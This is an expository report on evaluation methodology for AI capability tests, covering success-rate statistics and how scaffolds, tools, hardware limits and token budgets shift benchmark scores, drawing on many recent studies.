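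The same arithmetic applies to success rates. In the invented test, 30 failures have a likelihood ratio of about 0.29 for a success rate of 5% against one of 1%. They would lower the probability of the 5% hypothesis from 50% to about 22%, a substantial change that still leaves the question open. How much evidence is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. Kaur calculates that a regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than a needless delay, and who starts from even odds, needs a ratio of 0.01. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts to separate 1% from 0.5%, and 9,204 to separate 0.1% from 0.05%.

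A better test can provide more evidence than a longer one. Kaur considers a red-teaming procedure that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failure of this procedure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 0.1% case. To estimate the 90% figure, the evaluator has to run the procedure on models known to have the capability, which Kaur says laboratories almost never report doing. In the invented example, the evaluator could give the same machine to a model that has already reproduced the paper elsewhere. If that model also failed every time because of the missing library, the 30 original failures would be no evidence that the tested model lacked the skill.

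### One paper or many

The evaluator may want to claim that the model cannot reproduce machine-learning papers in general. Repeating the test on one paper gives an ever more precise success rate for that paper and no information about how much papers differ. In a simple statistical model, an average over *T* tasks with *r* attempts at each has a variance of

*B*/*T* + *W*/(*Tr*),

where *B* is the variance between tasks and *W* is the average variance between attempts at the same task. More attempts shrink only the second term. With a single paper, the first term stays at *B* however long the test runs.

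NIST's *New Report*, which announces a 2026 publication by the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. It also separates variance across repeated attempts at the same question from variance across questions. Models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. On the penguin set, however, they were more consistent on each question and differed more from one question to the next, so adding questions, rather than repeating them, would help relatively more there.

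An agent's success rate can vary widely between coding tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent solved 10 of the tasks in all eight runs and 83 in none. Such agents solve about one task in five, and if every task had that success rate, only about 20 would have gone unsolved in all eight runs by chance. Most of the 83 must therefore be harder for this agent than the average suggests. However, a task with a 10% success rate would still go unsolved in eight runs 43% of the time. AI agents did the analysis and the checking, but Nguyen has released the result of every run.

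If a model made one attempt at each of 30 randomly chosen papers and failed every time, the 9.5% bound would apply to its average success rate over the population the papers came from, rather than to its success rate on a single paper, as it would after 30 failed attempts at that paper. The average can be low even if the model always succeeds on a few papers. A model that always reproduced one paper in 20 and never reproduced the others would fail on all 30 about 21% of the time. The papers also have to be drawn from the population that the claim is about. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) accepts statistical predictions about further questions from the same test set, but points out that real-world tasks do not come from standardized sets.

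In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) study when a limited test can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. They first consider an evaluator who wants to estimate the average error in each of *m* environments, such as different fields of science. If nothing connects the environments, the number of tests must grow at least in proportion to *m*, because results in one give no information about another. If the environments share many of the same tasks, the evaluator can draw from a common pool and give each result more weight in the environments where that task is more common. The number of tests needed then depends mainly on how well one pool can cover all the environments, and the number of environments adds only a logarithmic factor.

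Wu and colleagues also consider claims about every task in a family, such as a claim that a model makes no arithmetic errors. They show that an evaluator who sees only the answers cannot in general verify such a claim without an enormous number of tests. They prove this by hiding a small block of exceptions at a random place among a vast number of inputs. Their example is a model that looks perfect but has hidden failures, and the argument works equally well for hidden successes. If a model failed on a million tasks except for one unbroken run of 100, a test of 2,500 tasks would miss the run about three times in four, and the evaluator could not distinguish the model from one that could do none of the tasks.

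A few tests can be enough when we know how errors are spread across inputs. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, simple rules that report whether certain digits of a binary number add up to an odd total. Any wrong parity function disagrees with the right one on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random tests would miss it only once in 1,024 times. Nobody has shown that language models' errors or successes are spread so evenly.

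### What more attempts cannot fix

Running more attempts tightens the bound on a model's success rate only for the configuration tested. If the evaluator sets the randomness of the output to zero and the model then does exactly the same thing every time, its success rate in that configuration is either 0 or 1, and one failure shows that it is 0. But that failure gives no bound on the same model's success rate with some randomness in its output, when it might find a working approach in one attempt out of ten.

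Kaur makes the same argument about prompts. A clean result on test prompts puts no upper limit on the harm rate in deployment unless the evaluator has a reason to link the two, because harmful cases could be extremely rare in the test and common in use. Similarly, in the invented example, the missing library could cause 299 failures on the isolated machine even if the model would succeed 80% of the time on a connected one.

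## How much does the scaffold change the result?

Another team might get a different result if it gave the invented model the same shell and the same 2 million tokens and replaced only the plain loop with a different scaffold. Researchers have run many experiments of this kind. In some, a new scaffold changed a model's score by more than 20 percentage points, and in others it made no more difference than repeating the test did.

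### Three scaffold designs

The simplest common scaffold is ReAct, in which the model acts, observes the result and acts again. The plain loop in the invented test works this way. If the model misreads the paper at the start, nothing in the loop prompts it to reconsider.

METR's Triframe makes several calls to the same model before every action.

1. An adviser call suggests a strategy.
2. Several actor calls, running in parallel, each propose an action.
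3. Several rater calls compare the proposals.
4. The scaffold carries out the action with the highest rating and begins again.

A bad proposal does no harm if the raters prefer another one, but each action costs more tokens than in ReAct.

A third design separates planning from execution. The model first writes a plan without access to any tools. The same model then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out with the tools. For the invented task, the plan might be to read the section on training, write the code, try it on a few images and then train the full classifier. This design may keep the model from straying from the task, but the model writes the plan before it has looked at the machine, so the plan can't allow for a missing library.

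Commercial coding scaffolds combine these ideas with other features. Claude Code runs a simple loop, but the model can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps, and the scaffold summarises the conversation when it gets long. The much smaller mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a shell tool and doesn't summarise the conversation, so an attempt ends when the conversation no longer fits in the model's context window.

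### Evidence that the scaffold matters a lot

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models from three companies on GAIA, a set of questions for a general assistant that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered the predictions before collecting data. The plan was for each model to attempt 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2) three times in each of three scaffolds. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

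Two of the three scaffolds were ReAct and planning before execution. In the third, Planner-Actor-Rater, a planner splits up the task, an actor works on the parts with tools, and a rater reviews progress and decides whether the work is finished. It resembles Triframe, but Triframe's raters choose between actions before the scaffold carries one out.

On Level 2, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 84% of questions correctly with Planner-Actor-Rater and 56% with ReAct, a gap of 28 points. These figures exclude runs interrupted by a software fault, in which Anthropic's service returned an error code that its published software could not read. The fault mostly affected the two scaffolds other than ReAct. Counting the interrupted runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points, which is right if they would all have failed anyway. The 28-point gap is right if they would have succeeded as often as the other runs.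 The actual gap may be between the two, because the fault occurred when a model fetched web pages, and questions that require this may be harder than average.

ReAct also differed from the other two scaffolds in its tools. It had a web browser and no text editor, while the others had a search tool and an editor. In Starace's regression, which covers both levels and leaves out the faulty runs, Opus's odds of a correct answer were about 3.3 times as high with Planner-Actor-Rater as with ReAct, and about 3.6 times as high with the scaffold that plans before execution. Those two scaffolds share a planning step and a set of tools, so either the planning or the tools could explain most of the gap.

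The evidence is cleaner for a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered only 22.6% of Level 1 questions correctly when it planned before execution, 23 points less than with its best scaffold. The confidence interval for that score did not overlap with those for the other two scaffolds. One of them had identical tools, so the arrangement of the calls must have made a large difference, and planning first lowered accuracy.

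Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off to keep costs predictable. A model that reasons at length before acting may already do some of the planning that a scaffold would impose, so the gaps between scaffolds could be smaller in ordinary use.

Some large score gaps come from how well a scaffold is connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, describe a study by Zheng and colleagues in which one model's scores varied by 27.4 points across five scaffolds. One of those scaffolds scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter, the code that links the scaffold to the benchmark, and 73.4% with the full adapter. An evaluator who had only the minimal adapter would have reported that the model was much weaker.

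Medical tasks show large effects too. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 tasks, three times each. On tasks that require facts from patient histories too long for a single context window, Google's Gemma4-26B averaged 0.49 in the ZeroClaw scaffold and 0.77 in OpenAI's Codex. Two scaffolds usually differed more in how often a model answered than in how good its answers were on questions it answered in both. A run that ends without an answer gets the same zero as a wrong answer, though it is much weaker evidence of the model's medical skill.

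### Evidence that the scaffold matters little

METR mostly uses the ReAct and Triframe scaffolds to estimate models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Some readers doubted the results because companies have put far more work into scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex. METR therefore measured Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe.

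To judge whether the differences could be due to chance, METR recalculated the time horizons on many random redraws of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the redraws, about as often as it lost. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant.

Quadrupling the token limit barely changed Opus 4.5's preliminary time horizon in Claude Code. METR first gave the model 8 million tokens per attempt. Its score had not clearly levelled off at that limit, so a shortage of tokens might have held Claude Code back. METR then repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens.

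The comparison still has limits. Claude Code and Codex are designed for use with a person who checks in on the work, but nobody did so in these runs. Many GPT-5 runs in Codex ended with an offer of further help, though no user was present to respond. METR also thinks that small changes to both scaffolds, such as a prompt not to give up early, could improve performance moderately. It tested the general GPT-5 model rather than GPT-5-Codex. It doubts that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller gain could still matter to someone relying on a negative finding.

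Studies of coding benchmarks have found similar results. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, ICML 2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks. The same model's pass rate differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points, or at most four tasks. Only the largest gap had a confidence interval that excluded zero. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. With a fixed token budget, a model could therefore fail a task it would otherwise solve because the scaffold used up the tokens too soon.

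*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on a larger sample of 642 software tasks. For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the best and worst scaffolds were less than 2 points apart. The third model, Inkling, solved 91.6% of the tasks in the OpenCode scaffold and 84.1% in Pi. Across all the results, the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded.

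Liu and Han reran the same model in the same scaffold, a control that most such studies lack. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs. They also tested four of the models on the 447 easier tasks. No scaffold was consistently best. On the easier tasks, they compared each pair of scaffolds for each model, and in eight of the twelve comparisons the difference was reliably within 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2), even though Claude Code sends the most text with each step and mini-SWE-agent sends the least.

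### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models on 15 tasks from tau-bench, which simulates customer service, using four scaffolds and one attempt per task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0.533 and 0.733 depending on the scaffold. When they repeated its best run with nothing changed, the score rose from 0.733 to 0.867. That increase is about two-thirds of the gap between the best and worst scaffolds.

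In that rerun, 13 of the 15 tasks had the same outcome as before, and the other two went from failure to success. Sonnet had failed four tasks the first time, so half of its failures disappeared without any change in the configuration. The outcomes varied even though the researchers had set the randomness of the output to zero. A second model played the customer, which added another source of variation.

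Noise also inflates the gap between the best and worst of several scaffolds, because the best score is more likely to have been lucky and the worst unlucky. If three scaffolds were equally good and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average gap would be about 3.4 points. That could account for much of the 6-point gap that Starace found for GPT-5.5 on Level 2, but not for a gap of 28 points. Small samples can also hide real differences. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

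Task difficulty affects how much the scaffold changes the result, for two reasons. When a model already solves nearly everything, as GLM-5.3 does on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a better scaffold can raise its score only slightly. Scaffold features also help only when the model runs into the problem they solve. Liu and Han cite a study in which software for managing the context window nearly doubled a small model's score when the window held 20,000 tokens. With a window of a million tokens, the same software would have been needed much less. In Starace's study, the gap for Opus was 3 points on Level 1 and 28 on Level 2 after excluding the faulty runs.

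Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. On Level 1, without the faulty runs, the gap shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus. On Level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, respectively. Safety evaluations usually test capable models on hard tasks, and in this study a capable model working on hard tasks was as sensitive to its scaffold as a weak one.

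Results also depend on the pairing of model and scaffold. Once Starace excluded the faulty runs, Planner-Actor-Rater clearly beat ReAct on Level 2 for the Anthropic models, but not for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview or GPT-5.5. In Liu and Han's study, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B. This deficit coincided with replies that hit the output length limit, which OpenCode does not let the model continue. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode solved 27 in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. Training may explain some of these differences. Liu and Han cite a finding that models fine-tuned on transcripts from one scaffold lose as much as 29 points in another, far more than models without that training.

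Finally, coding may depend less on the scaffold than other tasks do. A model with a shell can search, edit and test code whatever else the scaffold offers. Web browsing depends more on how the scaffold presents a page and which actions it allows.

### Dividing the variance between model and scaffold

Wang and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the variance in their medical scores to the scaffold and its interaction with the model, while Dan and colleagues attribute only 0.3% to the scaffold. These figures are shares of different totals, so they need not conflict.

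Dan and colleagues divide up the variance in whether a single attempt succeeds. The task accounts for 31.7% of it, the model for 2.65%, the scaffold for 0.29% and the interaction between model and scaffold for 0.36%. None of these explains the remaining 65%. Even the choice of model looks unimportant by this measure. Wang and colleagues first average the scores over all the tasks in a domain, which removes the differences between tasks and most of the luck, and then divide up the variance that is left.

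To compare the two, we can set aside the task and the unexplained variation in the coding study. The share of the scaffold and its interaction is then

(0.29 + 0.36) / (2.65 + 0.29 + 0.36) ≈ 20%.

This is close to the quarter in the medical study. The calculation is rough, since some of the measured interaction may be noise, but it shows that the scaffold is not trivial compared with the model, despite the 0.3% figure. The figure is small because both matter much less than which task the model attempts and how a particular run goes.

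Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, study a much broader set of results, about 30,000 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. This public comparison covers nine benchmarks and 13 scaffolds. They ask how reliably a benchmark ranks models if the ranking is supposed to hold in other scaffolds too. In simplified notation, with *t* tasks and *a* scaffolds, their measure is

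reliability = *M* / (*M* + *C*/*t* + *S*/*a* + *E*/(*ta*)),

where *M* is the variance in the models' general strength, *C* is the variance that arises because different tasks suit different models, *S* is the same for scaffolds, and *E* is everything else. A value of 1 would mean that the ranking reflects only general strength.

Adding tasks shrinks *C*/*t* and *E*/(*ta*) but not *S*/*a*. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark whose leaderboard has results from two scaffolds, the reliability of model rankings is 0.148, and an infinite number of similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153. Rankings of complete systems, each a model in its own scaffold, are far more reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99 across the nine benchmarks. A benchmark can therefore be a poor guide to which model is better even when it ranks complete systems very reliably.

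These figures concern rankings, but a finding that a model cannot do a task depends on an absolute score. Hardy and colleagues report that absolute scores are substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark they examined.

### The same average with different tasks solved

A finding that a model cannot do a particular task may not hold in another scaffold, even if the model's average score is similar in both. Suppose the invented evaluator tests ten papers. In the plain loop, the model always reproduces papers 1 to 5 and never the others. When it plans before execution, it always reproduces papers 4 to 8 and never the others. It scores 50% in both scaffolds, but the finding that it cannot reproduce papers 6, 7 and 8 holds only in the plain loop.

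Hardy and colleagues look for this pattern with a statistical model that predicts the log-odds of success, a rescaled probability, by adding up the effects of the task's difficulty, the AI model's strength, the scaffold's strength and each pairing of these. The scaffold-task effect is how much a scaffold helps or hurts on a particular task across the different AI models. They estimate an 84% probability that scaffold-task effects vary more than model-task effects. A scaffold could therefore change which tasks a system solves without improving its overall score. This evidence is only suggestive, because 84% leaves considerable doubt and each benchmark on the leaderboard has only two or three scaffolds.

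The paired results on SWE-Bench Pro V2 show how many failures a second scaffold can reverse. The counts below follow from the published pass rates and the numbers of tasks a model solved in only one of the two scaffolds.

| Model | First scaffold | Tasks failed, of 642 | Second scaffold | Failed tasks that it solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | mini-SWE-agent | 28 | Pi | 21 |
| GLM-5.3 | Pi | 22 | mini-SWE-agent | 15 |
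| Kimi K3 | mini-SWE-agent | 16 | OpenCode | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | OpenCode | 15 | mini-SWE-agent | 8 |
| Inkling | mini-SWE-agent | 65 | Pi | 27 |
| Inkling | Pi | 102 | mini-SWE-agent | 64 |

GLM-5.3 scored almost the same in mini-SWE-agent and Pi, yet in Pi it solved three-quarters of the tasks it had failed in mini-SWE-agent. Inkling did clearly worse in Pi, but even there it solved 27 of the 65 tasks it had failed in mini-SWE-agent.

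However, each count comes from one attempt per task, so a second attempt in the same scaffold might have reversed just as many outcomes. Liu and Han tested this on their 45 hardest tasks. Switching scaffolds changed the outcome on a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. The tasks that a model solved in only one scaffold also differed from run to run. If the scaffold had been the cause, those tasks should mostly have stayed the same.

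These results don't rule out the pattern that Hardy and colleagues describe. Liu and Han compared three mature scaffolds only on software repair. The leaderboard also covers web browsing, scientific programming and customer service, where a scaffold is more likely to lack something the task needs. On present evidence, if a model fails a coding task in one scaffold and succeeds in a new one, it may well have needed only another attempt. The change of scaffold is a more plausible explanation for other kinds of task.

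ComtradeBench, a set of data-collection tasks that Zhang and colleagues examined, provides a clearer example of a model failing in one scaffold and succeeding in another. In one task, the model has to fetch trade records page by page, remove duplicates and submit the rest. With a minimal scaffold that left all of this to the model, Llama-3.3-70B submitted no correct records in any of ten runs. With the benchmark's original scaffold, it submitted exactly the right records in all five runs. Luck can't plausibly explain the difference, since these results put the success rate below 26% in the minimal scaffold and above 55% in the original one, each with 95% confidence.

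In this case, though, the original scaffold carried out most of the task. It retried failed requests, removed the duplicates and submitted the result, and the data it submitted was identical for all seven models Zhang and colleagues tested in it. The success is therefore almost no evidence that Llama can do the task on its own. But the ten failures would have badly misled someone worried about what the whole system could do.

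Some negative findings hold across several scaffolds. *MedicalHarness* includes 28 tasks that involve long clinical workflows, such as finding every trial that a patient could join. On these tasks, Gemma4-26B failed all 84 attempts in OpenClaw and all 84 in Hermes, and it succeeded about once in 84 attempts in each of ZeroClaw and Codex. Yet the same model's score on patient histories rose from 0.49 in ZeroClaw to 0.77 in Codex. A scaffold that greatly helps a model with one kind of task may not help with another, so an evaluator can't estimate its effect on an untested task from its effect on a different one.

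For the invented paper, the evaluator could make 30 more attempts in a scaffold that plans before execution. If one of them succeeded, that would provide no evidence that planning helped, because with equally good scaffolds a single success would be as likely to fall in the first set as in the second. Five successes in the second set and none in the first would be evidence that planning helped, because with equally good scaffolds the chance that all five would fall in the second set is about 2.6%.

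Even the single success weakens the negative finding. If planning made no difference, the evaluator can pool the attempts, and one success in 60 gives a 95% upper bound of about 7.7% on the success rate, compared with just under 5% if all 60 had failed. If planning did help, the rate in the new scaffold could be higher still. Either way, the evaluator cannot yet claim that the model succeeds less than 5% of the time in both scaffolds.

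The transcripts can show whether a scaffold caused particular failures. Vats and Golev found that each scaffold had a characteristic way of failing with both models. Failures in Goose mostly involved faulty reasoning. In OpenHands-SDK they came from poor checking of the work or from reaching the turn limit, and in OpenCode from idle loops or running out of time. Small rules in the software can also decide the outcome. One of the tau-bench scaffolds ends the whole run if the model makes a formatting error in a tool call, while another lets the model continue. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, mini-SWE-agent stops any command after 30 seconds. If the invented scaffold had a rule like that, it would cut off the image classifier's training in every attempt unless the model ran the training in the background.

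## How much do tools and budgets change the result?

In the invented test, the evaluator could keep the plain loop and change only the model's tools, its machine's memory or its budget of 2 million tokens. Such changes have turned near-total failure into reliable success in some experiments and made no measurable difference in others.

### How a tool can turn failure into success

A tool can perform a step the model does badly, supply information it lacks, or let it check its work. In 2024, Google's Project Naptime gave models tools for calculating and checking, then ran them on a test that language models had just failed.

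The test came from *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024), Meta's set of security evaluations. A model received the source code of a small program and had to reply at once with an input that would exploit a flaw in it, without writing out any reasoning. Meta concluded that language models had some way to go before they performed well. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, thought the format made the tasks unrealistically hard. They let the models reason and take up to 16 steps per attempt, and gave them four tools:

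- a code browser, which finds where a program defines or uses a function;
- Python, for exact calculations such as converting a number to 32-bit binary;
- a debugger, which runs the program on a trial input and shows its internal state;
- a reporter, which submits a solution for automatic checking.

In Meta's paper, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 on the buffer overflow tests, in which an input has to overrun the memory set aside for it. With Naptime, it scored 0.71 in one attempt and 1.00 with ten. Extra attempts alone would probably not have raised the score this much. With Meta's prompt, 20 attempts gave only 0.20, all from partial solutions, and Glazunov and Brand expected that approach to level off at around 0.50. But they changed the tools, the number of steps and the room for reasoning at once, so the experiment does not show how much the tools contributed.

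METR found a much smaller gain in the same period. On 195 fairly easy agent tasks, OpenAI's later training of GPT-4 had raised a basic agent's success rate from 5% to 30%. METR then improved the prompts and added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. It also used more computation at each step, generating eight actions and carrying out the one that a separately trained model rated highest. The success rate rose only to 38%, an increase that was not statistically significant. One likely reason for the difference is that METR's basic agent already had a shell and Python, whereas Meta's test had no tools.

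### When a useful tool goes unused

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that supplies missing information. Trained annotators at the company Scale AI took 300 software and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each. For example, a database question might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The model being tested could ask for the details through a tool called ask_human. Another language model returned the missing detail if the question was about one, and otherwise replied only that the question was irrelevant.

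*HiL-Dynamics*, a follow-up by Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026), summarises the result as agents solving 80% to 90% of tasks with full information and at most about 30% with partial information and the tool. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The figures in the original paper vary widely. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks with full information and 39% with the tool, while GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86% and 5%. On the software tasks, no model solved more than 10% with the tool.

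The models mostly failed to ask for the missing details. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex obtained only 14% of them. The results with full information show that the tasks were not too hard for the model, but an evaluator who saw it fail when it could have asked for help might conclude that they were. The gap between having full information and having to ask for it would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks, because the researchers kept only tasks that the models could rarely solve without the missing details and that at least one model could nearly always solve with them.

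One tool may also be useful only with another. When the researchers let Claude Opus 4.6 ask questions but took away its tools for exploring the database, it obtained 11% of the missing details, down from 61%. Without looking at the data, the model was unlikely to notice that anything was missing.

Instructions affect whether a model uses a tool. In the follow-up, Trinh, Luu and colleagues tested commercial coding scaffolds, most of which already have a tool for asking the user questions. Some discouraged or blocked questions once the model had begun to write code. The researchers added a second tool for asking and much stronger instructions, including a warning that the model would fail if it did not ask. GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 7% to 53%, but Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code rose only from 3% to 15%. Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring the missing details from the existing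 code.

In the invented example, the evaluator could give the model a tool to write to the paper's author about the terse step. If the model never used it, 30 more failures would not show that the model would still fail after someone explained the step.

### When extra tools make no difference or do harm

Each extra tool gives a model more ways to fail. To benefit from Naptime, a model has to request the source code, write valid Python, run the program and report the result. Glazunov and Brand found that smaller models struggled to do all of this in one attempt. GPT-3.5 Turbo barely improved on the buffer overflow tests, scoring 0.21 in 20 attempts with Naptime and 0.19 with Meta's prompt.

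On a different set of tests, in which the model had to crash a program by corrupting its memory, Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with the tools when it had one attempt per task. After Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended shortcut from the tasks, it scored 0.27 without the tools and 0.22 with them. They published no error bars, so the difference may be due to chance. With 20 attempts, it did better with the tools, scoring 0.58 compared with 0.32 without them. Tools may therefore make a single attempt at an easy problem less likely to succeed but allow the model to solve harder problems given more attempts. An evaluator who made only one attempt per task would see the lower score but not the improvement.

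More recent comparisons have found tools that neither help nor hurt. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave their mathematics agent a library of research papers and the ability to delegate work to copies of itself. An earlier benchmark of open conjectures had tested both additions against a plain ReAct loop with minimal tools and found that neither affected accuracy. Adamczewski and Bloom included both anyway, because future models may make better use of them. The finding that a tool does not help may therefore apply only to the model tested.

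According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro, an older OpenAI model, solved six of 48 very hard problems in OpenAI's web app, with web search and code execution, and six in Epoch's own scaffold. It solved eight different problems across the two runs, but it might also have done so in two runs with identical tools.

### Memory and processor limits

The machine a model works on also limits what it can do, though reports mention it less often than the tools. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran one Claude model in one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The benchmark recommends memory and processor capacity for each task, and Anthropic tested six settings, from strict enforcement of those amounts to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement.

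Two effects explain the pattern. Under strict enforcement, the system stopped a run the moment it exceeded its allocation, and 5.8% of runs ended in infrastructure errors. Tripling the allocation cut the errors to 2.1%, but the score changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Above triple the allocation, the score rose faster than the errors fell. The extra memory let the model install large software packages or run demanding tests, so approaches that had been impossible began to work. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a standard set of data-science packages, which uses up a small machine's memory before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and don't need the packages.

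The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each. A study with one attempt per problem could not have detected this. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that scores from single runs of SWE-bench Verified vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points even when the setup stays the same. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench ran the tasks for version 4.0 with plenty of spare resources, then chose limits that do not affect the score, including a time limit of eight hours per task.

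As with scaffolds, tools and budgets can have a small effect on average and still decide the result on a single task. In the invented example, if loading the training images takes more memory than the machine allows, all 30 attempts may crash at the same point, even if the model would succeed on a machine with twice as much memory.

### How success grows with the token budget

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security firm Irregular, reports tests with far larger token budgets than usual. Older models had typically levelled off early; the agents in METR's 2024 study, for instance, had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. Models released from November 2025 onwards made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of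 the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In UK AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, or 5 to 6 points per doubling.

How much a larger budget helps depends heavily on the type of task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with the same plain loop. Models could submit answers repeatedly, and the scaffold summarised the conversation when it grew long. The table gives the average gain from raising the budget from the usual published level to a much higher one.

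| Benchmark | Type of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
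| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied greatly between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The small gains on the two software benchmarks also start from budgets that were already large. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. The invented test's budget of 2 million tokens is within the range where more tokens still help with software. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model's performance levelled off within 16,000 tokens. UK AISI suggests that a larger budget helps most when the model can check its own work, for example by running code.

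Feedback matters for the same reason. In half of their runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each submission was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, being allowed to resubmit raised the score by 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. The feedback had no significant effect on the FrontierMath problems and Terminal-Bench, where a model can test much of its work by running code.

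Longer tasks need larger token budgets. UK AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each of 289 software and security tasks with the time a skilled human would take. With each tenfold increase in human time, the number of tokens needed grew about five to ten times. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a one-hour task takes millions. If a skilled researcher would need ten hours to reproduce the invented paper, 2 million tokens would probably be too few for any current model. This estimate is rough because individual tasks vary widely around the trend and UK AISI has not tested the trend outside software and security.

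A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on this attack and on one against an industrial control system. It found gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off.

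UK AISI nevertheless keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it measures time horizons on its shorter security tasks. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that nobody could calculate a horizon. The institute acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do. For current frontier models, raising it to 50 million tokens increases the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 2-hour estimate is useful for comparing models but would be poor evidence that a model cannot do a ten-hour task.

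### What a budget of $300 left unsolved

The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark shows how hard it can be to tell whether a budget caused a failure. Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues the problems posed by Paul Erdős, chose 68 that were still unsolved as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. It gets one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and four other models solved none.

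Epoch then made more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and making some changes to the agent. The model solved five problems across all attempts.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution | Counted in the benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | Yes |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | No |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | No |
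| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | No |

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or over $44,000 for each problem solved, compared with about $10,000 in the benchmark run.

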